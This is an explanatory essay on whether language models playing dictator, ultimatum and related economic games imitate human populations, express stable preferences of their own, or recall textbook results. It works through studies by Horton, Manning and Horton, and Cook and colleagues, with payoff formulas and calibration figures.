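# Do language models in economic games simulate people or express preferences of their own?

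## What economic games measure, and three ways to read a model's answer

Economic games are experiments in which people's choices determine how much money they and others take home. Economists use them to study fairness, trust and cooperation because being generous in a game costs the player money, unlike giving a generous answer on a questionnaire. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads a description of the game and writes its choice, and in most of these tests no money changes hands.

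Many models give away half when they have $100 to divide with a stranger. On the population reading, that answer reflects how some human group behaves, as learned from human writing. On the own-preference reading, it shows a stable disposition of the model itself. On the recall-or-role reading, the model is repeating a known result or playing a role that the prompt suggests. A social scientist who hopes to replace survey respondents with models needs the population reading to be true, while someone who lets a model bargain for them has more reason to care about the model's own dispositions. "Preference" here means a stable pattern in choices, whether or not the model has feelings or consciousness. Most published studies tested models at least one generation behind the strongest ones of December 2026, so it matters which models each result comes from.

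### The games and the self-interested answer

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to split a sum of money with another player, who cannot change the split. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can veto the proposal, leaving both with nothing. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this would offer the smallest amount the rules allow. But human proposers commonly offer a good deal more than the minimum, and responders often reject low offers, giving up money to punish the proposer. A large offer is hard to interpret on its own because it may come from generosity or from fear of rejection. The dictator game removes the veto, so the proposer has no rejection to fear.

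In the trust game, the first player receives, say, $10 and may send any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. A self-interested second player would return nothing, so a self-interested first player who expects this would send nothing, and the pair would end up with $10 instead of the $30 they could have shared. Economists use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure reciprocity.

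The public goods game creates the same tension in a group. Each of *n* players starts with a sum *e* and contributes an amount *c* to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *m*, larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, and divides it equally among the players. Each player ends with *e* − *c* + (*m*/*n*) × (total contributions). With four players and a doubled pot, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and gives the other three $1.50 in total. A self-interested player contributes nothing, although everyone would double their money if they all contributed their full starting sum.

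The prisoner's dilemma is the two-person version with only two moves. If both players cooperate, each gets $3; if both defect, each gets $1; if only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet once end up with $1 each.

Self-interest makes a sharp prediction in all five games, and that is why economists start from it. Whatever a player gives up relative to that prediction has a price in dollars, and the price puts a bound on how much the player must care about something else. Take inequality aversion, the willingness to give up money to make payoffs more equal. Suppose a dictator counts every dollar of lead over the other player as a loss of β dollars. Giving *x* out of $100, up to half, leaves the dictator with 100 − *x* and a lead of 100 − 2*x*, so the dictator acts to maximise

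(100 − *x*) − β(100 − 2*x*).

Each further dollar given costs 1 and relieves 2β. The dictator gives nothing if β is below ½ and half if β is above it. An even split therefore places β above ½ without showing how far above. (This simple form has no room for the many people who give $20 or $30, so it is at best a rough summary of them.)

To learn more, the experimenter has to change the price of giving and collect more choices. Economists call the ranking of outcomes inferred from these choices a revealed preference, and they can infer one only if the choices are consistent. If someone picks an even split over a selfish one today and reverses the choice tomorrow, with nothing else changed, there is no single ranking to infer. Even a consistent ranking doesn't show the motive. A dictator may give half because they dislike inequality, respect a norm or want to look good in front of the experimenter.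 Economists have argued over these motives in people for decades, and a model's choices have more possible causes.

### How people divide the money

The usual benchmark for human giving is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, which pooled the results of more than a hundred dictator experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% of the sum on average, but very few gave close to that amount. The most common choice was to give nothing, which about 36% did. A second cluster of about 17% gave exactly half, and about 5% gave everything.

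These figures have held up fairly well. In a 2014 reanalysis, Zhang and Ortmann found Engel's results robust with one exception, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The exception concerns experiments that let the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel found that this option had no significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it clearly lowers giving.

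How the choice is framed also affects how much people give. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 39 experiments on a version of the dictator game in which the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. Recipients ended up with about 35.5% of the stakes in that version, against 27.5% when dictators gave. Giving also varies with the protocol, such as whether every participant decides as a dictator before chance picks the decisions that count. Judging whether a model that gives 35% is more generous than people therefore requires human data from the same set-up.

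### What happens when a model answers

A language model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing to make these predictions accurate. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. If the document describes a dictator game, a likely continuation might be a participant's decision or, equally, the next question on an exam paper.

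Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Human raters score the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those scores, as Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) explain in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which argues that models can stand in for human subjects. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. They may also train it on good answers that people have written. Most users meet this kind of model, called an aligned model. Its choice in a game thus has at least two sources, the writing it learned to predict and the answers that raters liked.

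Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable word. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers "50" with probability 90% and "30" with probability 10%. At temperature 0.5 those probabilities become roughly 99% and 1%, and at temperature 2 they become 75% and 25%. The spread of a model's answers therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose.

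Runs are usually independent, since the model has no memory of earlier ones unless the experimenter includes them in the prompt. A hundred runs are therefore a hundred draws from one probability distribution. Part of the dispute is whether these draws resemble answers from a hundred people or from one person asked a hundred times.

A persona is a description in the prompt of the person or type that the model is to act as. It can be very short. The basic dictator prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) opens with "You are a decision maker", and two variants differ only in adding "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker". A model's default choice is the one it makes without a persona.

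### One hundred even splits

In the basic prompt, the model has $100 to divide between itself and another player, and must reply with a single whole number, the amount to give away. Suppose a researcher runs this prompt 100 times at temperature 1 and gets "50" in 96 of the runs.

The example is invented, but real results are similar. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) ran dictator games on eight models, using ten neutral wordings, each repeated ten times, at temperature 1.0 and with a standard sum of $10. Most models centred on an even split, and Claude 3 Haiku and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek's chat model hardly deviated from it in any condition. But Qwen 2.5 7B leaned more often towards keeping the money, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and Llama 3 70B frequently gave most of it away. These models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

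The population reading has trouble explaining 96 even splits in 100 runs. If each run were a random draw from the people in Engel's data, about 17 would be even splits, and more than 25 would be surprising. Half is not the most common human choice either, since more people give nothing. A defender of this reading has to name a different population, perhaps people who write about sharing, or people who divide imaginary money and lose nothing by being fair. That is plausible, but it explains nothing without human data from such a group.

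How to read a model's answer also depends on whom the model is supposed to represent. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities that researchers often conflate. The model might act as one representative person, who gives the most common human answer. It might represent the whole population, with each run a new draw from it, which is roughly what Horton, Filippas and Manning have in mind when they compare models to random number generators. Or it might hold many identities, and a persona selects one of them. The spread of the model's default choices should match the human spread only if the model represents the whole population. If it holds many identities, its default choice is weak evidence about any human group, because nobody has specified which group to imitate. The test is then whether personas produce the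 right behaviour.

The own-preference reading explains the repetition more easily. An agent with a settled ranking of outcomes would make the same choice each time, and the four stray answers would be noise. Post-training is a likely origin of such a ranking, since raters presumably tend to like answers that sound fair. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) adopts this reading and uses a range of choices to estimate the ranking a model would need to have to make them. But a hundred repetitions of one question show only that the answer is repeatable, and a lookup table with one entry would give the same result without ranking anything. Evidence for a preference has to come from different questions whose answers are consistent with one ranking.

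An aligned model may well recall the dictator game, which appears in countless textbooks and papers. Cook and colleagues warn that a model may answer "like an economics student". But such a student would not obviously say 50, since the textbook prediction for a self-interested dictator is zero and the average in experiments is near 28. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated the possible splits of £10 for social appropriateness. The even split was rated highest whether a person or a language model acting for a person made the decision, and roughly 40% gave it their highest rating in both cases. So a model playing a decent participant, or an assistant on its best behaviour, would choose half without remembering any experiment. The same study may help explain why some models gave away most of the money, because nearly twice as many people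 chose giving away the whole sum as the most appropriate act when the dictator was a language model than when it was a person.

A role should fade when the experimenter removes whatever prompted it, while a preference should persist. But if a model acts as a fair-minded assistant in every conversation, whatever the prompt, the role is hard to tell apart from a preference. More runs will not remove this difficulty.

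The average of $50 is consistent with all three readings, so it cannot show which is right. A close match to the human average would not show this either. A model that gave $28 in every run would match Engel's mean almost exactly but resemble hardly anyone in the data. A model that gave $50 in 56 runs and nothing in the other 44 would have the same average but a completely different distribution. Scores of human-likeness can have the same problem. Liang points out that one such score, the probability of a model's answer among human answers, is highest when the model always gives the most common human answer, so a model can get the top score without any variation in its answers.

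Considering averages from several games together does not help much more. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama with human players. Qwen gave more than people did, both as dictator and as proposer in the ultimatum game, yet it contributed less than people to the public good. This pattern is hard to explain by a single trait of altruism, but inequality aversion could explain it, since an inequality-averse player has little reason to contribute when others are expected to hold back. If Qwen was recalling or acting, the games may have called up different scripts.

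### What each reading predicts when something changes

Researchers therefore change one feature of the game or the model and check whether the model's choices change. The table gives the predictions for a model that chooses an even split by default.

| What changes | Population reading | Own-preference reading | Recall-or-role reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Choices move to how that group really behaves, spread included | No firm prediction | Choices move to a stereotype of the persona, with little spread |
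| Wording, with the same payoffs | Choices move about as much as people's do | Little or no change | Large change if the new wording hides the familiar game or suggests another part |
| Stakes | The share given falls somewhat as the sum grows | Direction open, but all choices must fit one ranking | Little change while the game stays recognisable |
| Other player | Choices move as people's do | Direction open, but all choices must fit one ranking | No firm prediction |
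| Training stage | The base model already shows a human-like spread | The default probably appears or hardens in post-training | No firm prediction |

The gaps in the table limit what some experiments can show. A model with a strong preference for equality may still follow an instruction to act selfishly, so following a persona is not evidence against the own-preference reading. That reading also allows a preference to vary with the stakes and the other player, as long as the pattern is coherent. Training stage should affect recall and role differently. A base model has already been trained on the textbooks, so recall should be present from the start, whereas the assistant's role arrives with post-training. We therefore can't predict the effect of training stage without knowing which of the two is at work. The own-preference entry for training stage is also uncertain, because a disposition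 could come from the pretraining text rather than from the raters.

All three readings can apply to the same model. An aligned model might give half by default because of its post-training, imitate a particular human group fairly well when given a detailed persona, and give the textbook answer when the prompt contains the words "dictator game". How much each reading explains may vary by model and prompt.

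## The case that models stand in for people

Economists often reason about an imaginary person, *Homo economicus*, who has fixed preferences and always takes the best option. They put him in a market or a negotiation, change a price or a rule, and work out what he would do. Horton and colleagues propose using a language model, which they call *Homo silicus*, in the same way. The economist describes a situation in ordinary English, assigns the model possessions, information and preferences, and observes what it chooses. Their argument for this method is also an argument that language models simulate people.

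### Why human text might yield human choices

The case begins with the training text, which includes the theories and experimental results of most published social science. It also includes far more writing in which people haggle, negotiate job offers, decide how many hours to work and complain about prices. Horton and colleagues quote the Book of Proverbs on the buyer who criticizes the goods and then boasts about the purchase. People could see without game theory that bargainers hide what they are willing to pay, and a model can learn the pattern from many such passages even if its training text includes no papers on bargaining.

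The training objective is another reason to think that models stand in for people. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability *q* to the word that comes next, and its penalty is −log *q*. Suppose 70% of the passages that begin in a certain way continue with an even split and 30% with a selfish one. A model that assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that exaggerates the majority by assigning 90% and 10% has an average penalty of 0.76. The true frequencies give the lowest average penalty, so training pushes the model to reproduce the variety in human writing as well as its most common content.

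After post-training, a model will also apply a persona, such as someone who cares only about their own payoff, to whatever situation it is given next. This makes it more flexible than the usual tools of economics. An equation estimated on two-player games has no term for a third player or for friendship between the players, but a researcher can add either to a prompt in one sentence.

However, post-training also weakens the argument from the penalty. Once developers adjust a model towards the answers that raters like, there is little reason to expect that, by default, it will still make each choice as often as people do.

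It helps to separate two claims here. The strong claim is that a model's default choices already match people's. The weaker claim is that a model can match people once a researcher has given it suitable instructions. Horton and colleagues defend the weaker one. They advise against using models off the shelf, and they compare simulation to economic theory, which suggests where to look but still needs confirmation from human subjects. (They also have a stake in the method, since all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs their simulations.)

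### Default choices in six dictator games

Horton and colleagues' own data count against the strong claim. Their human benchmark comes from experiments run in 1998 and 1999. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin reported how 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, nearly all of them students, played 29 small games for money. Horton and colleagues used six of the dictator games, in which the dictator must choose between two fixed allocations, Left and Right. In Barc2, Left gives both players 400 units, while Right gives the other player 750 and the dictator 375. The dictator can nearly double the other player's money by giving up 25 units, which was about 17 US cents.

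An ordinary dictator game can't offer this choice because the total is fixed. Someone who gives away half of $100 may want equal payoffs, or may care only about the total, be indifferent between splits, and choose the even one. Charness and Rabin could tell these motives apart because generosity increases the total in several of their games.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model each played every game 100 times at temperature 1 without a persona. Their choices were far from people's. Llama tended to keep money for itself, and the other three tended to choose the larger total payoff. The strong claim therefore fails for these four models.

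When given one of three one-sentence personas, the same models did almost exactly what it required. The prompt was "You only care about the total payoff of both players" for efficient agents, "You only care about fairness between players" for inequality-averse agents, and "You only care about your own payoff" for self-interested agents. The main exception came in Berk23, where the dictator can give the other player 800 and keep 200, or leave both with nothing. Leaving both with nothing is the only equal outcome, but the inequality-averse versions of DeepSeek and Llama failed to choose it. None of Charness and Rabin's 36 human dictators chose it either.

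### Mixing three types into a population

If people differ in type, a crowd of agents with the right mix of types might behave like a crowd of people. To find the mix, Horton and colleagues record how often each persona chose Left in each game. They then search for three weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that bring the weighted average of these shares as close as possible to the human shares. They measure closeness by the sum of the squared differences over the six games.

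For GPT-4o the best weights are 0.37 efficient, 0.10 inequality-averse and 0.53 self-interested. In Barc2 the efficient agents choose Right, because a total of 1,125 is more than 800. The inequality-averse agents choose Left for the equal payoffs, and the self-interested agents choose Left for the extra 25. The predicted share of Left is therefore

0.37 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.53 × 1 = 0.63.

Of the 48 people who played this game, 52% chose Left. An 11-point gap is not surprising in a sample of that size. The table gives the same calculation for all six games, assuming that every agent follows its persona perfectly.

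| Game | Left (other player, dictator) | Right (other player, dictator) | People choosing Left | GPT-4o mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 52% | 63% |
| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 67% | 53% |
| Berk15 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 27% | 53% |
| Berk23 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Berk26 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 78% | 53% |
| Berk29 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 31% | 10% to 63% |

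Two of the games contain ties. In Berk26 both options add up to 800, and GPT-4o's efficient agents always took the even split. So a model told to care only about the total can appear to prefer equality when the total is fixed. In Berk29 the self-interested agents get 400 either way, so the prediction depends on how they break the tie.

Horton and colleagues give the human figure for Berk29 as 31% in their chart of the results but as .68 in the list of human shares for calculating the weights. The chart is correct, since Charness and Rabin's table has .31 for Left and .69 for Right. The .68 is probably a misprint that never entered the calculation. With .31, and with self-interested agents choosing Right in the tie, the best weights for GPT-4o are about 0.37, 0.10 and 0.54, almost exactly the published ones. With .68 they would be about 0.27, 0.23 and 0.50.

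A more serious problem is that the mixture predicts that 53% will choose Left in each of three games where the human share ranged from 27% to 78%. Only the self-interested agents choose Left in these games, so the mixture predicts the same share for all three, whatever the weights. Charness and Rabin's model of preferences suggests why people's choices differed between the games. In that model, a dictator who is ahead puts a weight ρ on the other player's money and 1 − ρ on their own. (This is the earlier formula for inequality aversion rearranged, with ρ in place of β.) Charness and Rabin estimate that a dictator who is behind puts a weight close to zero on the other player's money.

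In Berk15, Left is then worth 700 − 500ρ to the dictator and Right is worth 600, so the dictator shares if ρ is above 1/5. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1/3 in Barc8, where sharing leaves the dictator behind, and 1/2 in Berk26, where sharing costs 400. The percentage of people who choose Left, and so don't share, rises in the same order, from 27% to 67% to 78%. People who care about others to different degrees would produce that ordering, but three types who each care about one thing can't.

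### Where the proportions come from

GPT-4o provided agents that maximise the total, agents that equalise and self-interested agents, but the data from Charness and Rabin's participants determined the proportions of each in the mixture. A three-line program with one rule per type could play these six games about as well and would get similar weights, but that would not show that the program represents a population of students. The fit therefore shows that GPT-4o can enact the types, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o has learned how common they are.

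The weights also change with the model. The same human data gave Llama weights of 0.49, 0.00 and 0.51, and Claude and DeepSeek weights of 0.44, 0.00 and 0.56. If the weights measured how many people are inequality-averse, they would not depend on which model is used. Horton and colleagues call it "too strong" to infer that human dictators really are a mixture of the three types.

A language model is only worth using here if it can do something that the three-line program can't. The second test checks whether it can. Horton and colleagues kept the weights fixed and moved the agents to six two-stage games, also from Charness and Rabin, in which player A either accepts a fixed allocation or lets player B choose between two others. In Berk27, for instance, A can take 500 for each player or let B choose between 800 for A and 200 for B, or nothing for either. A self-interested A has to guess whether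 B would choose nothing for both, and the persona doesn't help with that guess.

Across the four models, the mean squared error in the share choosing Left fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the calibrated mixtures. The typical error fell from about 43 percentage points to 31. Of the 48 combinations of game, role and model in the results chart, the mixture was closer to people's choices in 28, further away in 12 and no different in 8.

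A typical miss of 31 points is still large. Predicting 50% every time would beat the calibrated agents, with a mean squared error of about 0.068 based on the human shares in Charness and Rabin's table. Squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and mixing types pulls predictions towards the middle, so some of the gain may not come from having the right weights. A comparison with arbitrary weights, such as a third of each type, would help show how much does.

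### Objections to learning about people from text

Most famous experiments, almost certainly including Charness and Rabin's, are in the training data. A model that had memorised the results would look like a good simulation until someone asked it a new question. Horton and colleagues test for this with a survey question that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians in the 1980s. In the question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the question as six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and with four different price rises. Left-wing personas judged the rises more harshly than right-wing ones, and larger rises generally got worse ratings.

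Horton and colleagues then had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and occasions, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday. It also wrote ten adversarial versions, designed to make the same personas answer differently. The left-to-right pattern held in both sets but weakened in translation into ten languages. On a four-point scale of fairness, socialist agents were 1.44 points below moderates in the original and only 0.60 below in translation. Liberal agents went from 0.73 below the moderates to 0.12 above them, which also put them slightly above the conservatives. Horton and colleagues suggest that the political labels mean different things outside English. That is plausible, since in much of Europe a liberal favours free markets.

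These variants make it unlikely that GPT-4 was just repeating the snow-shovel result. It could still have been drawing on the many texts that describe what socialists and libertarians think about markets, since every version kept the political label. Horton and colleagues report no human answers to the new versions, so the test shows that GPT-4's answers are fairly stable but not whether they are accurate.

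Horton and colleagues also use the dictator games to answer the memorisation objection. If the models had been reciting Charness and Rabin's results, their default choices would have matched the human shares, and they did not. This is a good reply, but it weakens the population reading, because the same mismatch refutes the strong claim. Horton and colleagues add that some memorising is useful. A weak student memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but a better one memorises what an equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game.

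Economists are also suspicious because they trust what people do more than what people say, and models learn from what people say. Horton and colleagues answer that much of the training text was not written to impress anyone, and that it includes records of purchases, ratings, and people working out how to get a better deal. But when Charness and Rabin asked Barcelona students how they would behave in hypothetical games, some of the answers suggested more inequality aversion than the games played for money did. A model that learned from what people say when no money is at stake might lean towards equality too. The four models did not lean that way by default in the dictator games, however, so the gap between what people say and what they do doesn't explain why the models diverged from people there.

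A model might also behave as a theory predicts because it has read the theory. Horton and colleagues discuss this as performativity, the term for theories that help make themselves true. It doesn't trouble them as long as the theory is correct, because they want a realistic model of people. That is reasonable for predicting behavior but not for testing the theory, because the simulation would match the theory whether or not people's behavior did.

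Horton and colleagues' best evidence that models have learned more than the textbooks comes from choices about gambles. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The economist Ryan Oprea found the same pattern after removing the risk, by paying participants the average of all the possible outcomes, and argued that people were reacting to complexity. Horton and colleagues ran both versions on five models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku showed the pattern with and without risk. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek more often gave the correct average, and showed the pattern most clearly under the persona "you are very bad at math". Horton and colleagues searched the literature and found no link between mathematical ability and the whole pattern that the models could have copied.

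If that is right, the models have learned something about how people make mistakes. But the more capable models were less human-like by default, and their errors were most human-like when they were prompted to play someone bad at maths. This again favours the weaker claim over the strong one, though it is also consistent with the models being good at playing a role.

### Predicting games that nobody had played

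Inventing new games is a more direct way to rule out memorised results. Manning and Horton (2025) did this on a large scale in *General Social Agents*. They warn that a prompt chosen only because it fits the data from one game may not work in another. An agent told to offer between $6 and $9 at random might match human offers in a $20 dictator game perfectly, but the instruction would make no sense with $5 to divide. "You are self-interested but fair" could fit the first game just as well and still make sense in the second. Manning and Horton therefore consider only prompts that express a theory of behaviour. They fit the weights on these prompts in one game and check them in related games before predicting behaviour in new ones.

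Manning and Horton fitted the weights on a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on, so a request shows roughly how many steps ahead the player has reasoned. Most people asked for 17 or 18. GPT-4o without a persona asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs. Manning and Horton note that Gao and colleagues had already found that models kept asking for 19 in this game, even with demographic personas, which are perhaps the most obvious way to make a model simulate a population.

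Manning and Horton wrote prompts for ten agents, most describing different depths of reasoning, and weighted the agents so that their combined answers fit 108 human answers as closely as possible. Almost half the weight went to an agent that thinks one to three steps ahead, and another third to one that varies between zero and five. The agents also predicted two variants of the game far better than default GPT-4o did, using the same weights. Other kinds of persona failed this check. When the candidates were historical figures, 89% of the weight went to Julius Caesar and the fit was poor. Ten agents that each always picked one particular number matched the original data perfectly but predicted both variants worse than default GPT-4o did.

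In four new games with 955 participants, the reasoning agents' error was 53% to 73% lower than default GPT-4o's. Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it. In some of these games the players compete for the bonus, and in others they can both get it. They drew 1,500 games at random and collected usable answers from 4,249 people in 1,490 of them. They had built the agents months before the games existed, and they registered the agents' answers and the analysis before any human played.

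On average, the mixture gave the option that a person actually chose 1.54 times the probability that default GPT-4o gave it. The factor was 1.38 against an equilibrium prediction and 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, a well-established account of how far ahead people think. (For all of these except the cognitive hierarchy model, Manning and Horton assumed that players choose at random a fifth of the time.) The mixture's advantage was smallest, at 1.22, over a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. The uniform guess therefore did better than default GPT-4o, by a factor of about 1.26.

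This supports the weaker claim much more strongly than the two-stage games do, but the strong claim again does badly. The agents can't have recalled the results, because none existed. They didn't have to discover the theory, though, since most of the prompts explain what it means to think *k* steps ahead and assign the agent a depth. GPT-4o worked out what such a person would do under hundreds of unfamiliar sets of rules, which no three-line program could do.

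The random draw allows Manning and Horton to extend the average result to all 883,320 games, but not beyond them. In every game, two players pick numbers, and the agents' types differ in how they reason, not in how much they care about the other player. For sharing, Manning and Horton fitted a separate set of agents to Charness and Rabin's games and tested them on new participants. These agents also had much less error than default agents. Both sets of agents needed human choices for calibration, so a researcher who wants to simulate an unfamiliar group would first have to collect some data from people.

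## The case that models have preferences of their own

Horton and colleagues treat a model's default choices as a problem to correct with personas and human data. For someone who lets a model bargain or invest for them, those defaults matter more than any choices the model can be made to make with a persona, because nobody can spell out in advance what they would want in every situation. The argument that models have preferences of their own is based on these defaults.

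Models differ in their default choices from one another as well as from people. Developers presumably train on much the same public text, so the models' answers ought to be more alike if they were all sampling one human population. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, the versions of GPT, Qwen and Llama accepted lower offers than people do as responders in the ultimatum game, but DeepSeek did not. The same four models played a risk game in which the player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. GPT and Llama were more cautious than people, while DeepSeek and Qwen were less cautious and mostly opened 50 boxes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve of their models avoided risk, but how strongly they did so varied with the laboratory that made them.

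Such differences could still be quirks. An economist would also check whether each model keeps its pattern when the sum of money changes, and whether a single formula for what the model values can reproduce its choices. If a person's choices met both conditions, an economist would normally say they reflect a preference.

### One game, three prompts

Cook and colleagues, from the Federal Reserve and Stanford, looked for this kind of evidence in ten models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and two versions of it with extra training in reasoning, AllenAI's OLMo 2, three Mistral models and two of Meta's Llama 4 models. All but the Llama models have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025. Cook and colleagues write that "LLMs don't actually want anything", and they use "preference" to mean a regularity in what a model chooses.

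In their dictator game, Player A offers a share of a pot to Player B, who can accept or reject it. If B rejects, A keeps the whole pot, so B can't punish a low offer. As a control, the models played a "pie game", in which A divides the pot in two and B picks which part to take. A selfish Player A should cut the pot in half, since B will take the larger part. Half is also the fair answer, so a model whose split is far from half has probably misunderstood the rules. The eight models that played the pie game all averaged between about 45% and 60% of the pot.

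Each model was given three versions of the dictator game. In the first, the pot "must be divided between us" and the model makes the user an offer. In the second, the model is told that it is Player A in a game between Players A and B. In the third, it advises Player A. The table shows the average offers implied by Cook and colleagues' regressions when the model doesn't have to explain its answer, leaving out any effect of pot size.

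| Model | Adviser to Player A | Player, sharing with the user | "You are Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
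| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Gemma 3 offered about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game, which is what a player would do if they understood both games and wanted only money. Most of the other models offered close to half in at least one of the player versions.

Some models gave far less as advisers. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44% when it was Player A itself but kept almost everything for the player it was advising. The gap may come entirely from a sentence in the adviser prompt, which includes Player A's objective of getting as many points as possible. The other two prompts don't mention an objective. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more generous with its own points than with someone else's.

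The two player prompts are a cleaner comparison because neither sets a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 16% to the user and 44% to Player B. Cook and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models fair because fairness pleases users, but a model trained to please users would be unlikely to offer the user less than it offers a stranger. Phi 4, however, offered more to the user (54%) than to Player B (45%).

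Cook and colleagues' main evidence that the preferences are consistent is that the share models offered hardly depended on the size of the pot. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because they report the effect per dollar to three decimal places, and an effect that rounds to zero could still add up over a large pot. They detected such a trend in OLMo 2 and Llama 4 Scout, though the rounded figures don't show its size. They found no such trend in the other models whose offers varied.

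The reasons models gave for their offers are more troubling. Phi 4 defended offering 40% by noting that offers of 40% to 50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 defended offering nothing as a bet that the other player would take something rather than nothing. Both reasons make sense in the ultimatum game, but here a rejection only makes Player A richer. If Phi 4 mixed up the two games, its 40% offer may have been caution rather than fairness, and the pie game wouldn't reveal the mistake. A model's explanation may not show how it arrived at its choice, though. Asking for an explanation changed the average offer by at most about six percentage points.

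### Why the best offer jumps from nothing to half

To describe the offers with a formula, Cook and colleagues use the model of inequality aversion that Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, developed to explain people's choices in experiments. A player in this model likes money, dislikes having more than the other player, and dislikes having less. If *p* is the share of the pot that Player A offers, the offer is worth

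*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − β × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − α × max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The first term is the money A keeps. The second is the utility A loses by ending up ahead, where β is the same aversion to having more as in the earlier formula for a dictator. The third is the utility A loses by ending up behind, which matters only if A gives away more than half.

For offers below half, the third term is zero, so the earlier formula applies. The value then changes with the offer at the rate 2β − 1. This rate turns from negative to positive as β passes ½, so the best offer jumps from nothing to half. A never gains by offering more than half, because doing so costs A money and leaves A with less than the other player.

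Fehr and Schmidt cite a dictator experiment in which about 60% of participants gave something between nothing and half. They accept that such data "clearly refuted" their formula's prediction that people would give either nothing or half. The prediction fits some models better than it fits people, although the formula was written for people. Cook and colleagues report that offers from several models cluster near nothing and near half, with the Llama 4 models alternating between the two.

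The formula depends only on shares, so it also predicts that a player will offer the same share of $10 as of $10,000. The models' behavior roughly matched this prediction, but so would that of a model that tended to answer "0.5".

Since a model doesn't make the same offer every time, Cook and colleagues treat its choices as partly random. They divide the possible offers into tenths of the pot and assume that the model chooses each with a probability proportional to exp(*v*(*p*)/λ). The model nearly always makes the offer with the highest *v*(*p*) when λ is small, and chooses almost at random when λ is large. They look for the values of α, β and λ that make the observed offers most likely.

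### Are models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues report their estimates as logarithms. For Mistral Small 3.1, the aversion to keeping more than half is 0.423. Since *e* to the power 0.423 is about 1.53, each dollar by which the model is ahead of the other player is as bad for the model as losing $1.53. The human figure they compare it with is −0.86, which converts to about 0.42. That would make the model more than three times as averse as people.

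But these figures measure different things. Cook and colleagues use α for the dislike of having more, whereas Fehr and Schmidt use it for the dislike of having less. The human figure comes from *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which follows Fehr and Schmidt's notation. It combined 85 estimates from 26 articles and found an average of 0.426 for the dislike of having less. The right comparison is its average for the dislike of having more, which is 0.290 (95% interval 0.212 to 0.366). Later that year, Nunnari and Pozzi enlarged the sample to 289 estimates from 40 articles in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), and this average rose to 0.331. The gap between Mistral Small 3.1 and people is therefore larger than Cook and colleagues thought.

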